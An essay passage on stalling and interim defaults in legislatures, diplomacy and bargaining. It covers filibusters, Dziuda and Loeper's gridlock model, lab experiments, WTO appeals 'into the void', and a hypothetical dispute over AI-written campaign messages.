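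None of this proves that the United States or Russia opposed the text in order to prolong the benefit. The American government says that humanitarian law already provides a framework for conduct in war and that guidelines would be better than a treaty. A government that honestly believed this would also oppose a treaty. Le Poidevin reports that Washington approached at least six countries to win support for its position on an earlier draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted a consensus. States without autonomous weapons also have an interest in the outcome, since they give up little by banning the weapons and may gain a good deal if their rivals have to stop, but nobody concludes from this that their humanitarian arguments are insincere.

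### The case for delay

A vote counts how many people prefer each option but not how much they care. If 60 members of the assembly slightly prefer to allow campaign messages and 40 think the messages are a grave danger, a quick vote doesn't show that the minority cares more. Gregory Wawro and Eric Schickler argued in 2006 that obstruction once did show this. In their model of the Senate before it adopted cloture in 1917, a minority showed how strongly it felt by obstructing, and the majority took notice, partly out of respect for the chamber's norms. They were reluctant to apply this to the modern Senate, where those norms have weakened. Fong and Krehbiel think obstruction still shows how strongly a minority feels, but for another reason. An obstructer that delays everything may end up with the bill it likes least, so it has to reveal which bills it most wants to avoid.

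John Patty's 2016 model, which Fong and Krehbiel summarise, treats obstruction as a burdensome way for legislators to show voters their determination or ideological purity. Senators who obstruct for this reason may care little about the interim default, so their conduct is not stalling. Others obstruct to get a decision. Koger recalls that in the late 1990s Senate Democrats repeatedly filibustered other business to bring campaign finance reform to the floor, because they wanted to change the law.

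A right to delay protects the people who hold it, who may not be the people who suffer under the interim default. This weakens the usual defence of delay, which is that it protects minorities. In 1964 southern senators held up the Civil Rights Act for weeks before the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end the debate. They were a minority in the Senate, but their delay prolonged discrimination against a minority that had almost no voice there.

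A stronger argument is that delay gives people time to learn. Suppose that the right verdict on campaign messages is worth 100 a month more to the public than the wrong one, and that the verdict will govern for 24 months whenever it begins. If another month of study would raise the assembly's chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 70%, the study is worth

0.1 × 100 × 24 = 240.

The public loses at most 60 by going without a verdict for that month, even if the interim default is the wrong rule, so the assembly should wait. But if the month is the last before an election and the stakes are 500 instead of 100, the public may lose as much as 300 by waiting, and the assembly should decide now.

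This calculation does not depend on why anyone asked for the study. If the messages are permitted in the meantime, the data campaign gains from the extra month whether or not anyone learns anything from the study. Its request may therefore be a stalling tactic and still deserve approval.

### When software makes obstruction cheap

If obstruction takes no effort, it no longer shows how strongly anyone feels. In September 2015 Roberto Calderoli, a senator from Italy's Northern League, submitted about 82 million amendments to a bill reforming the constitution. He had generated them with software that varied the wording. Considering them at one minute each would have taken the Senate more than 150 years. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, refused to admit them, and the Senate passed the bill the following month.

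Calderoli's software let him produce amendments with almost no effort, but the Senate did not have to consider them. The 82 million amendments were plainly not separate ideas, so Grasso could dismiss them together. Text from a modern language model is harder to dismiss in bulk. Objector, a British service that appeared in 2025, uses AI to find grounds for objecting to planning applications and then drafts letters for residents who oppose them. Each letter can refer to the particular site and the relevant policies, so a planning officer has to read it to find out whether it has merit.

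More letters do not necessarily cause more delay. British planning officers are supposed to weigh the relevant points, not the number of people making them, so a hundred letters about traffic at the same junction give them one question to consider. Officers can also use AI to group similar letters. A hundred different objections, each plausible enough to need an answer, would take longer. A language model can produce these with little effort, but an official who must give reasons for rejecting them, and perhaps defend those reasons in court, still has to be careful. How much AI lengthens a procedure will therefore depend on what officials must do with each submission.

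When stalling is easier, more defaults are also worth defending. If software cuts the stalling cost *c* in the assembly dispute from 20 a month to 5, the range of safe defaults for *p* = 0.4 shrinks from 20–60 to 35–45, and supporters begin to gain from protecting a halfway default.

Developers and well-funded campaigns have always been able to hire lawyers to find objections. Software now lets a resident look for them for a small fee, and that resident may raise a real defect that the council would otherwise have missed. The software helps such a resident and a determined staller equally, so its use is no evidence of bad faith.

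### Telling stalling from good faith

It is often hard to establish that obstruction is happening. The Congressional Research Service considers a definitive list of filibusters unfeasible, because senators can filibuster using many different rules and with more or less determination. Cloture motions are an unreliable guide, because Senate leaders also use them to manage business when nobody is evidently filibustering. Stalling is even harder to identify, because it depends on motive. Looking at who benefits narrows the search, but as the autonomous-weapons talks show, people can benefit from a delay they support for other reasons.

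A better test is whether the party would want the same delay if the default were reversed. The data campaign wants six more weeks of witnesses while the messages are permitted. Suppose instead that the systems refused to write any messages until the assembly had finished. The campaign would still have reason to want the witnesses if they matter to the quality of the verdict, but if it only wants to keep sending messages, it would ask for a quick decision.

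Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related reversal test in 2006 to check for bias towards existing arrangements. They ask people who think increasing some quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad whether reducing it would be good. Anyone who objects to both changes should explain why the present level is best. Their test concerns the policy itself and is meant to expose a bias that people may not know they have. Reversing the interim default instead tests a request about procedure, made by people who may be stalling deliberately.

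Reversing the default can make an honest party look like a staller. Suppose the data campaign does value a month of further evidence, at 30, with the same 40% chance of winning and a cost of 20. Under permission, it gains 60 a month by waiting, compared with what it expects from the verdict, so delay is worth 60 + 30 − 20 = 70. Under refusal, it expects to lose 40 a month by waiting, so delay is worth −40 + 30 − 20 = −30. The campaign would therefore want the delay only under permission, although it values the evidence equally in both cases. A fairer test is whether it would want the delay if the interim default neither helped nor hurt it. The campaign would, because the delay would still be worth 30 − 20 = 10, whereas a pure staller would not.

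Some honest reasons for delay also apply under only one default. An opponent who believes that the messages deceive voters may consistently say that the assembly should hurry while campaigns are sending them and take its time while they are not. Nobody can rerun an election, but a campaign that goes without the messages for a month can send them later. The test would wrongly count this against the opponent. It would also clear some people who have no interest in the evidence but want delay under any default, such as a lawyer who charges by the day or a politician performing for voters.

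The main practical difficulty is that the question is hypothetical, and a staller can lie. Events sometimes reverse the situation. In January 2022, Senate Republicans held a news conference to defend the filibuster, when some Democrats wanted to dismantle it to pass a voting rights package. By August 2026 Republicans had the majority, and President Trump was urging them to end the filibuster to pass a voter identification bill. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports that some senators under this pressure were putting their positions in writing. A Republican who defended the filibuster in 2022 and kept defending it while it held up the party's own bill has given better evidence of principle than any answer to a hypothetical question. The same defence will be weak evidence from January 2027, when Republicans are in the minority and benefit from the filibuster again.

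Even then, the evidence is not proof. A majority senator who keeps the filibuster may be like the moderate in Fong and Krehbiel's example, who gets a better set of bills because someone else delays the rest. A change of majority also changes which side wants to pass bills, but existing law remains the default. Reversing the default would require a rule that bills take effect unless senators vote them down.

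An assembly can also ask what the extra time is for. A campaign acting in good faith should be able to say which fact is in dispute, how long it will take to establish, and how the answer could change the verdict. For example, it might ask for three weeks to find out whether voters can tell that a machine wrote the message. Saying only that the issue is complex would not meet this standard. But a competent lawyer can find a question that meets it at almost any stage, and language models will make this easier. The standard is also hard on people with few resources, who may sense that something is wrong with the evidence before they can say what it is.

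A party's behaviour after the assembly grants its request may be more informative. Someone who wanted an answer will normally use it, even if it is unwelcome, while a staller will tend to raise another question. Late objections are suspicious for the same reason. Late in the September 2026 session of the talks on autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions to a text that most countries supported. But a negotiator may raise a point late because the draft has just changed or instructions from the capital have just arrived. In November, the Russian delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions allowing it to agree to negotiations of any kind. People in the room could not easily check whether that was a constraint or a tactic.

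A series of requests is better evidence of obstruction than a single request, but it takes time to appear. If each request delays the assembly by three weeks and polling day is six weeks away, two data requests are enough to stall the decision until then.

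## Why a default that lasts until replaced makes agreement harder

The assembly on campaign messages decides once, and its verdict ends the dispute. Most laws, however, stay in force until the legislature replaces them, so the verdict in one dispute is the interim default in the next. This is a *lasting default*, which economists call an endogenous status quo. More than two-thirds of United States federal spending in 2020 worked this way, including Social Security and Medicare, which continue every year unless Congress changes the law.

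People who expect to negotiate again may refuse a change they would otherwise welcome. In a recession, fiscal conservatives and liberals may both want the government to spend more. The conservatives may still vote against it if they expect the liberals to block a return to lower spending once the economy recovers. Their aim would be to protect their position in the next dispute, not to enjoy the default, since they too dislike the present level of spending.

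### How the next dispute affects the present vote

Dziuda and Loeper (2010) model this idea in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. Two players choose between two options in each of a series of periods. Their preferences change with circumstances from period to period. If both vote for the same option, it takes effect. If they disagree, the option from the previous period stays in force.

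Imagine that a standing committee replaces the assembly and can change the rule on campaign messages before each election. The parties behind the data campaign and the volunteer campaign sit on it, and any change needs the consent of both. What each party gains from permission, compared with refusal, depends on the circumstances of the election:

| Circumstances | Chance | Data party's gain from permission | Volunteer party's gain from permission |
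|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary election | 60% | +50 | −50 |
| Epidemic that stops door-knocking | 20% | +80 | +20 |
| Wave of forged messages | 20% | −20 | −80 |

The parties disagree about the messages only in ordinary elections. In an epidemic, both want them because the volunteers have no other way to reach voters. After a wave of forgeries, neither wants them because voters distrust every text they receive.

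Suppose two elections are left, and both matter equally. At the second, neither party has a future position to protect, so each votes for what it prefers. The default then matters only if the election is ordinary, because in the other two cases the parties agree on the same rule whatever the default is. Having permission as the default at the second election therefore raises the data party's expected payoff by 0.6 × 50 = 30 and lowers the volunteer party's by the same amount.

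If there is an epidemic at the first election and the default is refusal, the volunteer party would gain 20 from permission now but expects to lose 30 by making permission the next default. It votes no, and both parties go without messages they want. The reverse happens if the default is permission and forged messages are circulating. The data party would gain 20 now by switching to refusal but give up 30 later, so the messages continue against both parties' present interests. At the first election the two parties vote against each other in all three circumstances, although their preferences conflict in only one.

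Dziuda and Loeper express this with a voting threshold. A party votes for permission if its gain from permission at the present election is above the threshold. A threshold of zero means that it simply votes for what it prefers. The formula is

threshold now = (weight on the future) × (chance of disagreeing next time) × (average of next threshold − next gain, when they disagree).

Each party's bias thus comes from what it expects to want in the periods when the two disagree. At the last election the threshold is zero. At the one before, the data party's threshold is

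1 × 0.6 × (0 − 50) = −30,

so it votes for permission unless permission would cost it more than 30. The volunteer party's threshold is +30. If the second election mattered only half as much as the first, the thresholds would be −15 and +15, and the volunteer party would accept the messages in an epidemic.

Adding a third election shows how the bias builds up. With three elections to go, the parties know that they will disagree at the next one whatever happens. The data party's average gain from permission across all three circumstances is 42, so its threshold is now

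1 × 1 × (−30 − 42) = −72,

and the volunteer party's is +72. Because disagreement is more likely, the default matters more, so each party will sacrifice more to control it, which makes disagreement more likely still.

The direction of the bias depends on how the players' preferences compare. A party that likes permission in most elections may still defend refusal as the default if its opponent likes permission even more, because whenever the two disagree, the first party will be the one that wants refusal. Dziuda and Loeper call the bias partisanship because it leads players to ignore what they currently want and vote against a rival.

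### Gridlock, similar players and larger majorities

If players are patient enough and their preferences differ enough, the process ends in complete gridlock, where they almost never agree to change anything. The difference need not be large. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical examples, players whose preferences agree 64% of the time still approach complete gridlock as they become very patient.

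Even players with similar preferences can vote as if they were sharply opposed. In one version of this result, players' preferences vary independently and are sometimes extreme. Each player then wants the default to be the option that the other is less likely to support next time, and two nearly identical players can end up defending different options. In a later draft with the same title, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) add that if preferences always follow the same pattern and one player is always keener on a given option, the bias disappears as the two become alike, for any fixed degree of patience. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) state that gridlock can occur between players with arbitrarily similar preferences if they are sufficiently patient. The result does not mean that like-minded parties will always block each other.

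A larger required majority makes the problem worse. Take a committee of nine, ranked by how much they favour permission, whose preferences all rise and fall together. If five votes can change the rule, the fifth member decides the outcome in either direction. That member can always reverse a change later, so has no reason to vote strategically. If a change needs seven votes, the seventh-keenest member decides whether the committee moves to permission, and the third-keenest decides whether it moves to refusal. These two disagree more often than members near the middle would, and each is more biased because the other can block a reversal.

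The United States Senate's 60-vote requirement makes it harder to agree on changes to laws that continue until repealed. Dziuda and Loeper's 2011 draft also discusses the Byrd Rule, which makes it harder for the Senate to increase the budget deficit than to reduce it. Senators who expect to need higher spending later may refuse to cut it in good times because they could not easily restore it, so a rule intended to lower deficits can make them harder to reduce.

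In some cases, each player would rather let the other decide alone than have both keep their vetoes. A sole decision-maker at least responds to circumstances, which suits both players when they agree.

The harm from requiring unanimity depends on what happens while members wait. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) builds on a model by Eraslan and Merlo in which members divide a sum whose size changes randomly, and no member has a favourable default to protect. Everyone can gain by waiting for a larger sum, and members wait exactly when they should under unanimity, while majority rule can do worse.

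### What a sunset clause changes

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed. If every decision has one, the default is the same each time, so today's vote no longer affects tomorrow's bargaining position. Dziuda and Loeper show that each player then votes for whichever option it currently prefers.

Suppose permission in the example always expires after the election and refusal returns. The volunteer party can then accept the messages during an epidemic without worrying about the next election. The table gives each party's expected gain over two elections, compared with refusing the messages at both.

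| Arrangement | Data party | Volunteer party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting default, starting from refusal | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Fixed default of refusal | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Lasting default, starting from permission | 88 | −68 | 20 |
| Fixed default of permission | 92 | −52 | 40 |

Whichever rule they start with, both parties do better if it stays the default throughout than if each new rule they adopt becomes the default until it is replaced.

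Dziuda and Loeper's general result is weaker than this. They show that over a long enough series of decisions, some fixed default gives a higher total benefit than a lasting default, but not that every fixed default does. The result also requires the players' biases to settle down over time. If the players end up biased towards different options, it further requires, roughly, that at any given average of their preferences, the same player is usually keener on a given option. Without that further condition, a lasting default can be better because it leads players to show how much they care. A player with a mild preference may give way today to protect its future position, which improves the outcome if its opponent feels strongly.

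A fixed default can also be wrong for long periods. In the 2011 draft, Dziuda and Loeper consider an economy that alternates between two states, each tending to persist. The players may agree on one policy in the first state and the other policy in the second, and a lasting default keeps each agreement in force while it is useful. A fixed default suits only one of the states. In their numerical example, the lasting default does better than the fixed one only when the players' biases are small, and then only slightly. They suggest making the default depend on circumstances, much as many countries tie pensions to inflation. For campaign messages, the default could be refusal except when a public health order prevents canvassing.

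British income tax already operates under such an arrangement, lapsing unless Parliament renews it each year. About half of the American states have laws that close certain public agencies unless the legislature acts. Legislators usually justify these laws as a way to keep agencies under review. Dziuda and Loeper's argument would apply even if there were nothing to review, because it concerns how people vote before the rule takes effect.

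However, a sunset clause does not remove the advantage that the fixed default gives someone now. With a fixed default of refusal, the volunteer party saves 50 at every ordinary election by voting no. If it expects some other procedure to impose permission, it has the same reason to stall as under any favourable interim default. A sunset clause removes the motive to protect one's future position, so it helps only when that motive was preventing agreement. The expiry date is also a deadline, which can give someone a reason to wait.

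The parties may also disagree about which default to fix. The data party expects 92 if the default is permission and 32 if it is refusal, while the volunteer party expects −52 and 8. If the rule now in force is permission, the data party will veto a sunset clause that restores refusal, because it expects 88 even under the wasteful lasting default. Dziuda and Loeper acknowledge this problem and suspect that negotiations over procedure would suffer from the same partisanship as those over policy.

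A party may offer a sunset clause to win a particular vote. In the epidemic, the data party can propose allowing messages for this election only, and the volunteer party will accept because it gains 20 now and loses nothing later. But if the volunteer party stood to gain 40 from the messages, it would accept them even without the clause. The data party would then refuse to include one, because it wants permission to carry over. Parties therefore do not reliably adopt sunset clauses, even where these would make both better off on average.

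A less obvious way to reassure an opponent is to choose a worse policy. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, argue that an inefficient measure is easier to repeal because even its supporters will want to drop it when conditions improve. A reluctant party may therefore accept it while rejecting a better measure that could prove permanent. They suggest that this may be why some American Republicans opposed a carbon tax, which most economists consider efficient, and ended up with detailed regulation of power plants that a later administration set about repealing. In their model, having the worse policy available can benefit both sides when they are moderately polarised. Very similar parties don't need it, and very hostile ones would disagree about repealing even the bad policy.

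### When a lasting default helps

Lasting defaults work much better in some other models. In one by Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), two parties repeatedly divide a budget between a public good, which benefits both, and private benefits for each. One party makes the proposals, but it may lose that role to the other before the next round. If spending on the public good falls to zero whenever they disagree, the proposer favours its own private benefits and spends too little on the public good. If spending instead stays at the last agreed level, the proposer has a reason to raise it, because a high level will protect the proposer if it loses the role. Under certain conditions, the lasting default leaves both parties better off.

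Duffy and Kim (2023), in *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*, tested this with 150 students at the University of California, Irvine. In each round, a pair had 100 points to divide between a group account and two private ones. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. The players had a 40% chance of swapping roles before the next round, and the series had a 20% chance of ending. In some sessions, a rejection returned the group account to a single point, which was worth nothing to either player. In others, the group account stayed at the last agreed amount. One player in each pair always valued the group account more than the other.

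With the same valuations under both rules, the average accepted proposal put 47 points into the group account when the default was fixed and 57 when it was lasting. The lasting default therefore brought players closer to the efficient level of 65, as the theory predicts. But they accepted only 77% of proposals, compared with 89% under the fixed default. Duffy and Kim attribute this to the responder's stronger position. A responder who will still receive the benefit of 50 points in the group account has less to lose by rejecting a greedy offer.

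Total payoffs were only slightly higher with the lasting default (97.8% of the possible maximum) than with the fixed one (96.0%). These figures count only accepted proposals, so they exclude any losses from the additional rejections. The experiment supports the claims that a lasting default produces better agreements and that it makes agreement less frequent.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, finds another possible benefit. Two players divide something of value each period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing that period. If both stay flexible, they get the default division. When the default does not depend on what they do, anyone who commits demands everything, because a smaller demand isn't worth the cost.

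With a lasting default, a flexible player risks more than one bad period, because a rival who takes everything also sets the precedent for the next division. This makes it worth giving something up to insist on half. Pei shows that if players are patient and lose little by committing to a demand, they can settle into a pattern where both demand exactly half in almost every period. If half is worth 0.7 to each player and the whole is worth 1, they get nearly 1.4 between them, compared with at most 1 when the default is outside their control. But Pei proves only that this pattern is possible. In other possible patterns, players who fear the precedent fight over everything and waste most of it.

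These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study compares the lasting default with a different alternative. Dziuda and Loeper compare it with a well-chosen fixed default. In Duffy and Kim's experiment, the fixed default is close to the worst available outcome, so almost any lasting agreement will improve on it. A lasting default might well have looked worse compared with a fixed default of 50 points.

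The players' fears also differ. In Bowen, Chen and Eraslan's model, the parties' preferences stay the same but power changes hands, and both parties value what the default protects. In Dziuda and Loeper's, circumstances change and the players worry about being stuck with a policy that no longer suits them. They also have only two options, so neither can offer the other a larger share as compensation. Pei's players can divide their surplus as finely as they like, and their preferences never change.

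Rules on campaign messages could resemble either kind of model. If both parties value a public archive of all campaign messages, both might support a lasting default because it would stop whichever party is in power from closing the archive. Permission to write personalised messages is more like Dziuda and Loeper's case, because the technology changes quickly, the parties' interests in it may change too, and each has reason to fear a rule it cannot undo. Permission within limits would give them more room to bargain.

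### Vetoes and losses in the laboratory

A party with a veto can shift the default further in its favour as well as preserve it. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies three people who repeatedly divide a fixed sum. A proposal needs the support of the veto player and at least one other person, and if it fails the last division applies again. Nunnari shows that an equilibrium always exists in which the veto player eventually gets almost everything. The veto player takes part of one person's share, gives the other a small immediate gain in return for their vote, and keeps the rest. The new division becomes the default, and the veto player blocks any attempt to reverse it. The process is slower when the other two are patient, because they demand more for votes that they realise will weaken their future position.

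Nunnari tested the theory with 96 students at the University of California, San Diego, in eight sessions. Each committee divided 60 units, worth two dollars, in every round. After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 75% in half the sessions and 50% in the others. A higher chance gives players more reason to think about later rounds, so it represents greater patience.

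The veto player's share tended to grow over the rounds, and grew faster in the less patient committees. Divisions that gave the veto player at least two-thirds of the money made up 36% of outcomes in patient committees and 43% in impatient ones. Once a committee reached such a division, it stayed in that range in at least 97% of later rounds. The theory predicts that nearly equal divisions will disappear immediately, but they survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% in impatient ones. Perhaps some students thought equality was fair, or the two weaker members saw that they needed to protect each other.

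This experiment shows how someone can exploit a lasting default through a series of agreements. It does not test Dziuda and Loeper's explanation of gridlock, which depends on preferences changing, because the players always wanted more money. Nunnari's theory suggests that letting only members without a veto make proposals would keep the veto player's share where it started. The experiment varied only patience, so it provides no evidence on whether this remedy would work.

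Vetoes also slow agreement when there is nothing to gain by waiting. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, found that committees took longer to decide when one member had a veto, and that veto players were much less willing to compromise than other members. *Dissertation abstract* (2007) reports similar findings from experiments in which the money shrank by 50% or by 5% each time a proposal failed, so delay left less for everyone, including the veto player. The veto players were not stalling to keep a favourable default, though they may have been holding out for a larger share, as the states with a veto perhaps did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

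People may also resist a change because they see it as a loss. In *Reference point effects in legislative bargaining*, Christiansen and Kagel (2019) had groups of three decide by majority vote where to put a bus stop and how much each member would receive or pay. In one version, each person started with 600 units and the group had another 100 to distribute. In the other, each started with 700 and the group had to collect 200, with nobody paying more than 100. The possible final payoffs were the same in both versions, so people who cared only about their final payoff should have behaved the same way.

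Groups passed 78% of first proposals when distributing gains and 69% when sharing costs. With 39 participants distributing gains and 66 sharing costs, the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.11, or 0.05 when Christiansen and Kagel counted every stage of bargaining). Most of the difference came from one kind of offer, a nearly equal split that the person who cared most about the location often proposed to the person who cared least. Recipients accepted 80% of these offers when distributing gains, but only 42% when sharing costs.

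A campaign that has used personalised messages for a year may likewise see a ban as a cut, while one that has never had them may see the same ban as a missed opportunity. The interim default could slow agreement even if nobody meant to stall or worried about the next dispute. This is an extrapolation, because the experimenter, not an earlier agreement, set the participants' starting amounts. In practice, this effect would also be hard to distinguish from entrenchment.

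In a laboratory, experimenters can change the default while keeping everything else the same. Duffy and Kim even used the same series lengths under both rules, so that neither group had more time to reach a good agreement. Experimenters also know what each outcome is worth to each participant, which nobody knows about senators or diplomats. The results are therefore good evidence that a default can change how people bargain.

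These experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a legislature. The participants were mostly students playing for modest sums, about 24 dollars on average in Duffy and Kim's two-hour sessions. They had no voters to answer to and no long history with their opponents. They could delay a decision only by rejecting a proposal, whereas a campaign can also request more witnesses or challenge the evidence. No one had an honest reason to want more time, so the results can't be used to work out how to distinguish stalling from good faith.

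None of them lets the participants' preferences change from round to round, as Dziuda and Loeper's explanation of gridlock requires. An experimenter could test the explanation directly without much difficulty, by giving pairs of participants the payoffs from the three kinds of election above and comparing a lasting default with a fixed one. If the theory is right, volunteers with a lasting default of refusal should reject the messages even during an epidemic, but accept them when they know the permission will expire. The test would still leave out the parties' first dispute, which would be over the default itself, because the experimenter would choose it for them.

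## Two cases in which the default changed: trade rulings and New York public-sector contracts

Outside the laboratory, institutions sometimes change an interim default and continue to settle the same kind of dispute. The founders of the World Trade Organization (WTO) changed the default for trade rulings in 1995, and the United States in effect changed it back in 2019. New York changed the default for public employees' contracts several times between 1972 and 1982.

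### How the losing side in a trade dispute gave up its veto

In a trade dispute, one government (the *complainant*) accuses another (the *respondent*) of breaking a trade agreement. Suppose the respondent has imposed a tariff it promised not to. If talks fail, a panel of experts hears both sides and issues a ruling. The tariff stays until the ruling takes effect, and the respondent never has to compensate the complainant for that period, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. The interim default therefore favours a respondent that expects to lose.

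Before the WTO existed, a ruling took effect only if the member governments adopted it by consensus, so the loser could block it by objecting. South Centre's *Crisis at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019) recounts how negotiators reversed this rule. From 1995, a ruling took effect unless every member opposed it, which was unlikely because the winner would have to oppose it too. The European Communities and some others worried that a bad ruling would now take effect automatically. As a safeguard, the negotiators created the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal.

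The losing side had given up its veto but gained the right to delay a ruling by appealing. An appeal suspended the ruling, but the judges were supposed to decide within 90 days. A respondent that lost the appeal and still did not comply could face retaliation, such as new tariffs on its exports.

Respondents can also cause a shorter delay at the start of a case by blocking the complainant's first request for a panel. They can't block the request if the complainant repeats it at a later meeting. Kanth (2026) reports in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* that India blocked a Chinese request about tariffs on solar cells on 22 May 2026 and that members set up the panel on 23 June, so the block delayed the case by about a month.

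### Appeals that nobody can hear

Every WTO member can veto the appointment of appeal judges, and from 2017 the United States used its veto to block all new ones. The terms of two of the last three judges expired in December 2019, which left too few to hear an appeal, and the remaining judge's term ended in 2020. The rules on appeals have not changed, so a losing government can still file one, and the ruling still cannot take effect until judges decide the appeal. A respondent that loses can therefore block the ruling again by appealing, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void".

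A week after the Appellate Body lost its quorum, the United States appealed a ruling in a dispute with India over American anti-subsidy duties. According to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. appeals WTO dispute to non-functioning Appellate Body*, the appeal indefinitely blocked India from retaliating.

In April 2020 nineteen other members, counting the European Union as one, announced a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promised to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration for as long as the Appellate Body could not hear them. According to the website WTO Plurilaterals, the parties sign an agreement for their dispute when the panel begins work. A party that dislikes the ruling can have the panel suspend its proceedings before the ruling becomes public, and then has 20 days to appeal. Three arbitrators, chosen at random from a pool of ten, must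 issue an award within 90 days, and the parties have agreed in advance to abide by it.

*Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) covers the 25 rulings that panels issued from 2020 to 2022. Three came in disputes between members of the arrangement. In the other 22, the arrangement did not prevent an appeal into the void, and a party made one in 18 (82%). Respondents filed 17 of the 18. A losing respondent can escape the ruling by appealing, but a losing complainant gains almost nothing from an appeal that nobody can decide. The other appeal came from China, which had lost a complaint about American duties on solar products. That appeal stopped members from adopting the ruling but could not reverse it.

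Where the parties had agreed to arbitration, respondents appealed two of their five losses. Three of these disputes fell under the arrangement. The other two were between the European Union and Turkey, which had not joined but made a separate agreement for each case. Those two are also among Pahis's 22, so a cleaner comparison leaves them out:

| Agreement on arbitration | Rulings | Appeals | Share |
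|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18, into the void | 90% |
| Arrangement or separate agreement | 5 | 2, to arbitrators | 40% |

If the 20 appeals had been spread randomly across the 25 disputes, the arbitration group would have had two or fewer about 4% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats each appeal as an independent decision, although the United States filed eight of the 18 appeals into the void and India filed three. Governments also choose whether to accept arbitration, and those that do may be more willing to comply with rulings anyway.

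Costa Rica's dispute with Mexico over avocados is a partial answer to the last objection. Both countries joined the arrangement after Mexico requested a panel in 2018 but before the panel ruled in 2022. Costa Rica therefore gave up its chance to appeal into the void before it knew that it would lose, and it accepted the ruling when it lost. It knew it was the respondent, so it had some reason not to join. But one country's decision is weak evidence, and Costa Rica may have accepted the ruling because it thought an appeal was hopeless.

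### Why the appeal rate did not rise

In Pahis's count, 80% of the rulings went to an appeal of some kind. This is close to the earlier rate, though one might expect more appeals if the void gives losing governments a veto. Estimates of the earlier rate vary with the years and rulings counted. *Busier than ever* (2018) gives an average of 68%, Chatham House gives about two-thirds for rulings in original proceedings, and Pahis cites about 90% for a run of 105 recent rulings.

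Losing respondents may be appealing at a similar rate to before but for different reasons. They used to appeal because they might win, and because even a hopeless appeal let them keep their tariffs for some more months. An appeal can now be neither won nor lost. The steady rate therefore does not rule out stalling, but the 82% figure alone is not evidence that the void changed anyone's behaviour.

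The share of appeals that came from respondents would be more informative than the overall rates, which are all that Pahis compares. Respondents filing 17 out of 18 appeals is a large change if complainants used to file a third of them, but hardly a change if respondents had always filed nearly all of them because they lost most cases. Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, in *INFORMING WTO REFORM*, describe a dataset of disputes up to mid-2020 that covers the parties, the rulings and the appeal stage, and it would be a good place to look for the earlier share.

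Complainants do appeal when an appeal is available. The European Union, which had brought a complaint about China's treatment of intellectual property, appealed the panel's ruling, leading to the second award under the arbitration arrangement. The arbitrators reversed parts of the ruling. China has since said that it fully complied, although it does not find the award persuasive, according to Kanth (2025), in *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty*.

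### Bargaining while an appeal is pending

The lack of a working Appellate Body also affects disputes that the parties try to settle themselves. In 2008 the Philippines complained about Thai taxes and customs rules on imported cigarettes, and in 2011 it won. Two later panels found that Thailand was still not complying. Thailand appealed both rulings in 2019, before the Appellate Body lost its quorum. When the Philippines asked for permission to retaliate in February 2020, Thailand replied that its appeals were still pending.

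An Australian diplomat then mediated between Thailand and the Philippines. In June 2022, after 18 months, they agreed to set up a regular channel for talks that might lead to a settlement. Pahis is sceptical of this as a model, because without a deal Thailand could carry on as before and the Philippines would go on suffering the breach without a remedy. In Nash's terms, the disagreement point favoured Thailand. This would have been true even if Thailand had filed both appeals in good faith, because the United States, not Thailand, was blocking the judges' appointment.

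The European Union and Turkey started from a more balanced position because each had lost a case to the other. When they agreed to arbitration in March 2022, the Union had known for three months how the panel had ruled on its steel restrictions. Either side could have blocked the ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. Each gave up that option to protect the ruling it had won. Pahis warns that other complainants might imitate this by deliberately breaking a trade rule to provoke a counterclaim they can trade away, and that this could lead to a trade war.

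Respondents outside the arrangement may also face some retaliation. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate without the WTO's permission when a losing government appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, and Brazil later did the same. Such a power makes stalling less attractive, though it helps a small country less because its market matters less to exporters.

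### The United States' reasons, and who uses the void

At each regular meeting, Colombia proposes on behalf of a large group of members that the WTO begin selecting judges, and the United States refuses. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* recorded the hundredth refusal in September 2026. On 24 November, the proposal had the support of 132 members and failed for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

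The American government argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. At the October meeting it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Japan's trade ministry, METI, has compiled earlier American complaints: the judges ignored the 90-day limit, stayed on cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on questions they did not need to answer, reviewed domestic law and treated their own rulings as precedent. The United States also says it cannot accept a fully working Appellate Body while reform talks continue.

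Some of the US objections are hard to dismiss as a pretext. The Obama administration had already blocked the reappointment of individual judges when the Appellate Body still had enough members to hear cases, so nobody could escape a ruling by appealing to a body that couldn't function. The United States also loses something when it is the complainant. In September 2025 it protested that its legal victories often bring no real results because respondents delay or fail to correct the breach.

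Still, a government can believe all its criticisms of the Appellate Body and also find it convenient that the body has no judges. In October 2026 members discussed making panel rulings final, which would remove both the Appellate Body and the option of blocking a ruling by appealing to it. The United States should welcome this change if it objects only to the judges' conduct, and resist it if it also values being able to block rulings. Resistance would not prove that motive, though, since a government might reasonably want someone to review a panel's mistakes.

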